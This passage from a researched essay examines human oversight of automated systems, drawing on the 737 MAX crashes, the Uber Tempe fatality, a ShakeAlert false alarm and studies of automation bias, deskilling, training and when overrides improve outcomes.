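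The crew of flight 610 did the same for several minutes. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered it each time until the last few activations, when their corrections were too small. They acted quickly but never completed the diagnosis. KNKT reports that the first officer was trying to finish a checklist while the stall warning contradicted the other instruments and air traffic control issued eight heading changes. Near the end, the captain handed over control without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer did not apply enough, and the force on his control column rose to 103 pounds.

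By the time of the Ethiopian crash, the FAA had instructed pilots to cut electrical power to the stabiliser if this happened. The crew discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, apparently used them after the second activation. But this did not put the aircraft back in balance, because the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling hard. About half a minute before impact, the data suggest that power to the stabiliser was back on, and MCAS activated again.

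After the first crash, the FAA estimated the risk of leaving the software unchanged. It assumed that one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond properly and predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, according to the House Transportation Committee. One in a hundred is the lowest failure rate that Britain's HSE thinks a company can achieve. If the FAA had used the more usual rate of one in ten, and the risk rose in proportion, it would have predicted more than 150 crashes. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, as CBS News reported.

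### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated system was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to monitor it and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened from the car's data and video:

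| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Changes the classification repeatedly between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
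| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Still looking down |
| About 1.0 | Braking still suppressed | Looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions when predicting her path. It therefore kept treating someone walking steadily across the road as a new object that was standing still or moving along another lane. Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary braking. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator.

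By a rough calculation, the operator had about 4.5 seconds to notice the pedestrian, understand the danger and press the brake pedal in time to stop. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity. From 44 mph it would have needed about 22 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. To stop short of the pedestrian, the operator therefore had to be braking hard at least 1.1 seconds before the projected impact. The operator had a clear line of sight from 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

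An alert would not have been an adequate substitute for watching the road. If the system had alerted the operator as soon as it identified the emergency, the operator would have had only about a tenth of a second to start braking in time to stop. Braking later could still have reduced the speed of the impact.

Opacity would have made the task harder even for an attentive operator. The tablet in the car showed the route and the car's movement, but not that the system was having trouble classifying what was ahead. Uber also expected operators to take over only if a collision was imminent, so they had to judge whether the car would brake by itself. An operator who waited until 2.5 seconds before impact for the car to slow down would have had 1.4 seconds left to start braking.

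The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. A television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. But the NTSB also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and too little protection against automation complacency, the loss of attention that can come with monitoring a system that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

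Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. With the factory braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but it would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact without needing a person to act.

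When Uber resumed testing, it removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's braking switched on and limited the cars to 25 mph. At that speed, a car would take about 9.5 seconds to cover the 350 feet that separated the car and the pedestrian at first detection, so the lower limit helps the overseer as much as reacting much faster would.

### From seconds to days in a disaster

Emergency services make some decisions in seconds and others over several days:

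| Decision | Typical time available | What a person can do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake warning | Seconds | Cancel a false warning after it has gone out |
| Dispatch | About a minute | Ask the caller another question and override the software |
| Evacuation | Hours | Compare forecasts and phone people near the hazard |
| Forecasting | Days | Examine the data, run other models and consult colleagues |

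These categories are rough. A flash flood can leave only minutes for an evacuation, and a dispatcher with a low-priority patient may have much longer than a minute.

In a dispatch room, management and regulation can shorten the time available to intervene as much as the patient's condition does. Norwegian rules require emergency medical centres to answer 90% of calls within ten seconds. Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 dispatchers in Oslo for *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*. The dispatchers described rushing calls because others were waiting. Whether they asked about a patient's medical history and regular medication depended on how busy they were. Workload and the time limits also made it harder for them to consult someone when in doubt.

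A dispatcher would need those steps to check a model. A centre that adds software and also shortens its target for handling calls may leave no one time to catch the software's mistakes. The interviews can't show how often rushed calls led to errors, but they suggest that checking is among the first things dispatchers skip when rushed. Lack of time is also why the FDA doubts that health professionals can independently review software's advice on urgent decisions.

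Most of the time needed for an evacuation comes after the decision to order it. Suppose a model predicts at 4 p.m. that floodwater will reach a town at midnight, and the town takes five hours to empty. The duty officer has three hours to check the forecast, decide and issue the order. If the model instead predicts that the water will arrive at 9 p.m., the officer has no time to check anything, even though the water is still five hours away.

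The officer can gain time by starting with steps that can be reversed at little cost if the forecast proves wrong. Sending buses to the town and opening shelters at 4 p.m. might cut the evacuation from five hours to four, which would give the officer another hour to find out whether the forecast is right.

Forecasters with several days can do the review that is most important for opaque models, such as checking an unusual prediction against measurements the model did not use. The time they have also depends on workload, since a forecaster with plenty of time for one river may have very little for each of 50.

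### A false earthquake warning in Nevada

Earthquake warning leaves no time for a person to review the output. Sensors near the epicentre detect the first waves, and software sends a warning that can reach people before the stronger shaking, which travels at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second. If detection and delivery take six seconds, people within about 21 kilometres of the epicentre feel the shaking before the warning arrives. Adding 15 seconds for a seismologist to review the warning would extend that zone to about 74 kilometres. For a moderate earthquake, that could include most of the places where the shaking is strong enough to do damage.

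On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the warning system run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert reached phones through the federal emergency alert system, the MyShake app and phone operating systems. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025), it reached people hundreds of miles away, including in the San Francisco Bay Area, and confused emergency managers and the public. USGS quickly removed the alert, but people had already received it.

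According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the software misinterpreted data from five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the data processing centres. A fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth had picked up local noise in a city. The system had safeguards against such false alerts, but they "proved insufficient". These preliminary findings describe faults in equipment and processing rules, and don't suggest that an opaque model was to blame.

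The five stations appeared to provide independent evidence, but three of them shared a communications fault. Even with enough time, a seismologist who didn't know about the fault might have approved the warning.

USGS is changing how the software handles false triggers while keeping its fast detection. One possible rule would count stations that share a communications link as a single source. In Nevada, that would have reduced five apparent detections to three. The rule could also delay a real warning in a region with few stations, so someone has to weigh that risk against the risk of false alarms before the next earthquake.

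### Deciding in advance

When an overseer has too little time to intervene, people can still control what a system does by setting its operating limits, thresholds and fallback before it runs. For example, the operators of a flood barrier could let software close the barrier when two separately powered gauges agree, forbid it to open the barrier during a storm, and have a technician take over if the gauges disagree.

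Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose "anticipatory" oversight for AI agents that carry out long series of actions, such as an assistant that handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of the assistant, and reviewing the overall pattern later could miss serious harm until it had happened. They instead want a person to specify the agent's rules, constraints and values beforehand, along with the conditions under which it must hand a case over, and then to inspect the results and revise those instructions. They consider this arguably compatible with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. If it is, that would help to answer whether the Act permits systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene.

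They present it as a complement to live oversight. Gaube and colleagues likewise distinguish correcting individual outputs in real time from "systemic" oversight, such as retraining the model or redesigning the work. For earthquake warnings, almost all useful oversight would be systemic.

A system that hands control to a person needs to do so early enough for that person to take over. Uber's system alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Automated lane keeping under UN Regulation 157 handles this better, because the car keeps driving while the driver prepares to take over and has a fallback if the driver doesn't.

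Designers also have to choose what happens if the person does not respond. If software recommends an ambulance and the call-taker is busy, the patient could die waiting for approval, so it may be safer to send the ambulance after 20 seconds and let the call-taker cancel it. If software recommends opening a floodgate above an occupied campsite, the gate should stay closed unless a person approves.

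In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, the management professor Michael Santoro argues more broadly for deciding in advance. He says that late human intervention is too slow and inconsistent to be reliable, and that overseers often share the biases and information gaps the system was meant to overcome. If dispatch software sends police disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods, he would re-examine its training data and its measure of risk before asking dispatchers to override individual recommendations. An override in one district can also have unplanned effects on another. After a failure, Santoro would ask why the designers had not anticipated it.

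Santoro extends this to the contextual clues that people use. A white van means little by itself, but how and where someone drives it may make an officer suspicious. He thinks that if such clues are systematic enough to guide people, designers can and should build them into the model.

Santoro's argument is strongest when an overseer has only seconds to intervene, and the accidents in Tempe and on the 737 MAX support it. Both designs relied on late human intervention that better engineering could have made less necessary. The argument is less persuasive when the overseer has hours. A duty officer may learn that a sluice gate has jammed or that a bridge on the evacuation route has collapsed, and the model may have no input for either. Santoro does want managers to keep monitoring results, but that would help more in later floods than in the current one.

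The main objection to limits set in advance is that the people who set them cannot foresee everything. For example, a landslide may change a river's course before a flood, making the forecast wrong even though every reading is within its permitted range. Revising the rules after an inspection helps only once somebody has discovered the gap, which may not happen until after a disaster.

Operating limits can also miss ordinary events. Uber had restricted its cars to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 mph and most weather other than heavy rain and snow. The car in Tempe was within those limits, but its software was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely.

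Asking those people to review the limits before a system goes into service would catch some of these omissions. For hazards nobody has thought of, the best protection is often to give the system less power or more time, as Uber did when it cut its speed limit. A flood barrier that moves slowly and can reverse gives its operators some chance to correct a mistake they did not foresee. Earthquake warnings can't be slowed down, so their designers have to accept some false alarms and make them easy to cancel.

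## What overseers must know and how they keep their skill

Extra time helps only an overseer who can tell that something is wrong and knows what to do about it. That takes three kinds of competence: knowing the task, knowing how the particular model fails, and knowing how and when to intervene. Someone can be expert in one and a beginner in the others. A paramedic with twenty years' experience may recognise a cardiac arrest from a few words but not know that the software on the screen processes English speech as if it were Danish.

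### Who knows what

In a dispatch centre, people usually know the task best. About 70% of Copenhagen's call-takers were nurses and the rest were paramedics. Blomberg and colleagues report that these call-takers received six weeks of training in communication, prioritising calls and giving resuscitation instructions. But a clinical background doesn't guarantee skill at this job. The 15 dispatchers Jamtli and colleagues interviewed in Oslo had a median of two years in the role, and only one had worked in a stroke unit. *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle* cites studies in which dispatchers recognised between 46% and 98% of cardiac arrests. A centre near the bottom of that range should probably improve its call-taking before it relies on call-takers to correct a classifier.

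Few people on shift know how the model fails. Copenhagen's call-takers had only brief training on the alerts, and only the developers and the researchers who later audited the software's mistakes knew in detail how it failed. Call-takers also have limited power to intervene. They can ignore an alert on one call, but a supervisor or medical director, who may not be there at night, usually decides whether to switch the software off for the whole room.

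In a national crisis room, the three kinds of competence tend to belong to different people who rarely work together. A hydrologist knows how the river behaves. The agency that built the flood model knows which storms its training data left out. The duty officer can order an evacuation, but may have come from the police or the civil service and know little about rivers or models. Kates and Martuscello argue in *Keeping humans in the loop* that emergency managers should understand how an AI system can fail and stay able to do its tasks by hand. One reason is that many of the most robust systems rely on a cloud service, and a flood or fire can cut the network connection to it. The duty officer needs to know which forecasts to question and whom to phone, but doesn't need a hydrologist's expertise.

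Overseers must know when not to intervene as well as when to do so. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research on people who monitor ships from a remote control room. The skilled operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and at managing an emergency with several alarms sounding.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes this competence both more important and harder to keep. Designers leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate, and they also ask the operator to monitor the machine. But vigilance research had already shown that even motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens.

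When the machine fails, the operator has to take over a process that is already in trouble. This requires practised skill and up-to-date knowledge of the state of the process. An operator who has only been watching loses that skill over time and may not have that knowledge. Bainbridge noticed that the problem was hidden in early automated plants because their operators had learned the work by hand, which their successors would not have done. She concluded that the most reliable systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

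A centre that introduces a classifier today has the same temporary advantage, because its call-takers learned to recognise a cardiac arrest without alerts. Recruits who arrive in five years may never have worked a shift without them.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experiments, found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. A call-taker who is questioning a caller, typing and watching a screen works under much the same conditions. Regaining attention also takes time. Saghafian and colleagues cite an estimate that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking control. That is nearly three times the ten-second minimum in the UN regulation on automated lane keeping.

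### When experts follow wrong advice

Automation bias leads people to miss problems because the machine did not flag them (omission errors) and to follow the machine's advice when it is wrong (commission errors).

Aviation Today (2000) described an early demonstration in which the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had 80 students fly a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid responded to events far less reliably than those who had only the instruments.

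Professionals make the same mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence from medicine, including an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly, suggestion right | Graded correctly, suggestion wrong |
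|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, and no patient depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have been less careful than they would be at work. On the other hand, the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which gave the radiologists many more chances to become suspicious than they would have with a model that errs once in a hundred cases.

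A second experiment in Sánchez's review concerns omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They evidently took the absence of a prompt to mean that the breast was healthy. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the 32-point drop is hard to dismiss.

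People may be about as susceptible to wrong advice from a person as from a machine. When researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert, the advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent. A centre might therefore learn something about its staff's susceptibility to wrong AI advice by looking at how often they challenge a confident colleague.

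### Whether skill fades

Colonoscopy has provided the most direct evidence on skill loss, because doctors now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen and hospitals routinely record how many growths each doctor finds. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

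Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and speculated that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal, because the study was not randomised and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

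| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in either group, although they had expected the improvement to persist. The result counts against both the hope that AI would teach doctors and the fear that it would deskill them.

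The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The timing also differed. The Norwegian doctors had given the AI up, whereas the Polish doctors were presumably still using it for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it. Someone who expects help most of the time may search less carefully when it is missing, without having lost any ability. (The endoscopist Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival camps.)

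There is even less evidence about people who learn with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better quality measures in the later work of endoscopists trained with this tool, but the study evaluated only six people, using existing records.

A dispatch centre resembles the Polish hospitals more than the Norwegian ones, because its software is available for most calls but not all. Copenhagen's downtime occurred at random and call-takers couldn't tell when it was happening, so it also provided an easy test of how well they work without the software. If they recognise a smaller share of cardiac arrests on downtime calls from one year to the next, they may be losing skill or vigilance.

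### Whether training helps

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This conclusion is fair for training that only tells people about the problem, but it would be too pessimistic to say that training achieves nothing.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

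Those physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference after adjustment was 14 points. If the three sound recommendations did no harm, the loss on the three corrupted cases was about 28 points. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

**Warnings.** Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to classify invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated, a task most could do well unaided. A simulated AI gave advice that was systematically wrong about some samples. In the first experiment, with 175 students, telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better from its errors than telling them it was right 80% of the time. In the second, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in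 the third, people who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

Vicente and Matute then removed the AI and gave participants 25 more samples. Their earlier work had found that people keep repeating a biased AI's mistakes after it is removed, and in this study the warnings reduced that repetition. A centre can apply the first result at no cost by telling call-takers that the software misses 15 arrests in 100 instead of saying that it finds 85.

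Letting trainees see the machine fail has worked better than only warning them that it might. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it failed to report two of the ten faults during training.

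In the test that followed, the aid failed to report two faults. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% missed the first fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had seen the aid fail. For the second fault, the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%. The warned group had learned quickly from its own mistake, but in a dispatch centre such a mistake could harm a patient.

The benefit did not extend to wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment in the same series, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Training for Copenhagen's software would therefore need recordings of both missed arrests and false alerts. The audit of the software's errors suggests starting with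 callers who report normal breathing and callers who don't speak Danish.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested how robust the effect is. They gave 88 students a similar task, and the aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the beginning of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of those students followed it, compared with 20.4% of the rest. In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen the early failure checked more thoroughly throughout, even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered.

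Two hours is a short time, and neither experiment followed the students after that day. A call-taker in Copenhagen saw an alert two or three times a month. It is not known whether one bad experience in a training room still has an effect after half a year in which the system has been right whenever it gave no alert, and it would be unwise to assume that it does.

The same experiment revealed a mistake that training may not prevent. Five of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end had first opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five had apparently looked at the numbers without taking them in.

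**Cues on the screen.** A trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* varied the display rather than the training. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which again contained errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

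That is encouraging, but the lights would help least with errors that all the models share. In the Swedish ambulance trial, coloured marks had almost no effect on whether dispatchers followed the advice, so a centre would have to test such a display on its own staff.

**Feedback and manual practice.** People learn from experience only if they find out how their decisions turned out. Jamtli and colleagues found that dispatchers in Oslo mostly did not, and concluded that this made it harder for the dispatchers to evaluate their own assessments. Call-takers in Copenhagen lacked this feedback too. Sending each call-taker the hospital diagnosis for a few of their calls every month would help them improve at the task and, where the software had raised or missed an alert, learn how it fails.

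The best guide to manual practice comes from aviation. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well despite years of automation, but they had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display. By analogy, a call-taker should practise deciding what is wrong with the patient, since typing skills will probably last without practice.

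### Licences and recurrent checks

The EU AI Act requires overseers to have the "necessary competence, training and authority", but it sets no syllabus, number of hours or retest. Vicente and Matute likewise criticize current legislation for leaving the overseer's competencies undefined. The US memorandum M-25-21 at least requires periodic training.

Aviation regulators specify much more. Under European rules, an airline pilot qualifies for a particular type of aircraft and must renew that qualification every year. The airline also checks its pilots every six months, normally in a simulator where they rehearse failures too dangerous to practise in the air. To carry passengers, a pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days.

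European air traffic controllers need an endorsement for the unit where they work, and it lasts at most three years. Their employer must set a minimum number of hours they work in the position, and a controller who is away from it for more than 90 days can't go straight back to it. Refresher training includes emergencies and unusual situations.

Under these rules, competence is specific to one system and can expire. Copenhagen's six weeks of training seem substantial by comparison, since trainees already have a nursing or paramedic qualification, but they prepare people to answer emergency calls, and none of the three subjects covers the software.

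A dispatch centre could adopt the principle without the paperwork. Each of Copenhagen's 65 or so call-takers could spend four hours in a simulator twice a year, handling recorded cardiac-arrest calls that the software had missed, false alerts, and a run of calls with the software off. This would take about 520 hours a year in total, or about a third of one full-time job, which is small compared with the cost of running an ambulance service.

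The centre would also need a new briefing whenever the provider retrained the model, because the model may now make different mistakes. Pilots similarly take extra training when they switch to a different variant of their aircraft. But such training can't cover a function that the manufacturer has left out of the manuals, as happened with the 737 MAX.

### Designing the job

A well-trained overseer can still fail in a badly designed job. Faas and colleagues asked 12 graders to oversee an AI. One said the layout brought back old habits from marking exams and led to regrading every answer. Some felt useless, bored or tired. Others felt guilty because they were looking for points the AI had wrongly awarded, and so only ever lowered a student's mark.

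One participant looked instead for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better experience. The graders wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for and to discuss odd cases with colleagues. When they designed their own screens, two of the four groups left out the button for accepting each mark because it encouraged them to redo every mark.

Faas and colleagues combined these findings with research on work design into twelve considerations, including variety of skills, feedback on the effect of an intervention, freedom to decide when and how to check, and contact with the people affected. The participants were in their twenties and early thirties and did the task only briefly, so nobody has shown that a job built this way keeps overseers alert over years of night shifts. The considerations are still a better starting point than having overseers passively watch a screen.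 They can also conflict with each other. Some participants wanted the AI to look and chat like a colleague, but Faas and colleagues note that this might increase bias.

Extra tasks relieve boredom, but people monitor automation worst when several tasks compete for their attention. Rotating overseers between tasks avoids this problem. For example, an overseer could watch the flood model for a while, then hand it to a colleague and take calls.

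How long an overseer's turn should last depends on how much happens during it. Britain has long limited air traffic controllers, who are busy directing aircraft, to two hours at a time before a break of at least 30 minutes. The half-hour in Bainbridge's argument is a more realistic limit for someone watching a screen where almost nothing changes.

The number of systems per person also needs a limit, which a centre can estimate. Suppose each system needs its overseer once an hour, at random, for four minutes. While a person with three systems deals with one of them, the chance that another needs attention is

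1 − e^(−2 × 4/60) ≈ 12%

With ten systems, the 2 becomes a 9 and the chance rises to 45%. The formula assumes that the systems run into trouble independently, but in a storm all ten may need the same person within a few minutes. A centre that bases its staffing on an ordinary week will then have too few overseers.

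## When a human override improves the outcome

Even well-trained, well-rested overseers can make results worse, because they can reject a model's correct outputs as well as correct its errors. Whether overriding helps depends on how often they do each and how often the model is wrong.

### The break-even point

Take a decision with two options, such as whether to send an ambulance, and a model that chooses correctly with probability a. The overseer overrides its right outputs at rate f and its wrong outputs at rate h. With only two options, overriding a wrong output always gives the right decision, and overriding a right output always gives a wrong one. The share of correct decisions is therefore

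a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The model alone would have achieved a, so oversight raises accuracy only if (1 − a)h is greater than af, or

h / f > a / (1 − a)

For a model that is right 95% of the time, the right-hand side is 19. The overseer has to be more than 19 times as likely to override an error as to override a correct output. Here are the results over 10,000 cases for an overseer who catches 60% of the errors:

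| | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Overrides 2% of correct outputs | 300 | 190 | 96.1% |
| Overrides 5% of correct outputs | 300 | 475 | 93.3% |

The overseer catches the same 300 errors in both cases, so a centre that counted only those catches would see no difference between them. The break-even point is an f of about 3.2%, and it falls as models improve. If the model were right 99% of the time, an overseer who caught 60% of its errors would break even after overriding only 0.6% of its correct outputs.

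When a decision has two options, overrides improve outcomes on balance if more than half of them are right. In the table, 61% are right when the overseer wrongly overrides 2% of the model's correct outputs, and 39% when the overseer does so for 5%. A centre can check its own share by following up only the cases where staff overrode the model, which is much less work than following up every case. The requirement is stricter with more than two options, because someone who correctly rejects the model's choice of hospital may still pick another wrong one.

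Spangler and colleagues calculated that dispatchers in the Swedish ambulance trial would have been right more often if they had always followed the software.

### When some errors are much worse than others

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, which is seldom true in an emergency. Let M be the harm from a model error that an override would have prevented, and N the harm from a needless override. The condition becomes

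h / f > (a / (1 − a)) × (N / M)

Suppose a flood model's all-clears are right 99% of the time, and leaving a town in the path of a flood is 50 times as bad as evacuating it needlessly. For overrides to do more good than harm, a duty officer must be about twice as likely to override a wrong all-clear as a right one, compared with 99 times as likely if both errors were equally bad. In 1,000 all-clears, an officer who caught six of the ten wrong ones could order almost 300 needless evacuations and still do more good than harm. But residents would stop obeying long before the 300th, so each needless evacuation does more harm than the last, and the officer can justify far fewer than this calculation suggests.

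Suppose only 20% of the model's flood warnings are right, and cancelling a true warning is 50 times as bad as letting a false one stand. Although most warnings are false, letting an officer cancel them improves the outcome on average only if the officer is more than 12.5 times as likely to cancel a false warning as a true one. An agency could reflect this in its rules by letting one officer order an evacuation against the model's advice but requiring two to call one off.

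The relative severity of the two errors can also show that the model's warning threshold is too high. If a missed flood were more than 99 times as bad as a needless evacuation, the required ratio would drop below 1, and an officer who overrode all-clears at random would improve on the model. The agency should then lower the threshold instead of relying on the officer to compensate.

### People, AI, and the two together

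Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its advice and a person made the final decision. The results are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores:

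| Human and AI together, compared with | g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Whichever was better alone, where that was the human | +0.46 |
| Whichever was better alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The loss occurred on tasks where the AI outperformed people. In one set of experiments, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy. People were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's advice, so their overrides lowered accuracy by four percentage points compared with the AI alone. When the same researchers gave people an equally accurate AI for identifying birds, people's accuracy rose from 81% to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust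 themselves over the machine.

Being better than the software at the task isn't always enough to improve the outcome. In Copenhagen, call-takers were slightly better than the software at telling cardiac arrests from other calls, by the rough d′ comparison, but the alerts produced no significant gain.

The analysis is a limited guide for emergency services. It leaves out tasks that people or AI cannot do alone, and the experiments may not resemble real workplaces. Almost 98% of the variation between results came from something other than chance, so the average is a poor predictor of how any particular dispatch tool will perform. The analysis also compares the combination with whichever did better, people alone or AI alone, and a service often doesn't know in advance which that will be. Most importantly, many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that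 it may be worth keeping people in a process where the AI is more accurate on average, if they reduce the number of rare but very serious errors.

Later studies of generative AI show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

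Combinations of people and AI did better in the new analysis when each handled different parts of a task. Experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so the division may not have caused the better results. But the finding fits the override condition, since a person who gathers facts the model lacks, such as a call-taker who asks about the patient's breathing, has more to contribute than one who repeats the model's judgement.

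In the 2024 results, people gained more from the AI's help where the AI was stronger, although they still fell short of the AI. These results don't support the conclusion in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) that better models may lead to worse outcomes. A better model is harder for the overseer to beat, but that doesn't mean the decisions get worse. The paper's main complaint is sounder. It is about "humanwashing", the habit of mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look safe without showing what effect the human has.

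### Green's case against requiring oversight

Ben Green made a broader version of that complaint in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), before most of these laws existed. He examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that a person have discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight. He argues that all three kinds of policy require something people cannot reliably do. Adding a token human is enough to avoid the restriction on solely automated decisions, people with real discretion tend to use it badly, and none of the policies defines "meaningful".

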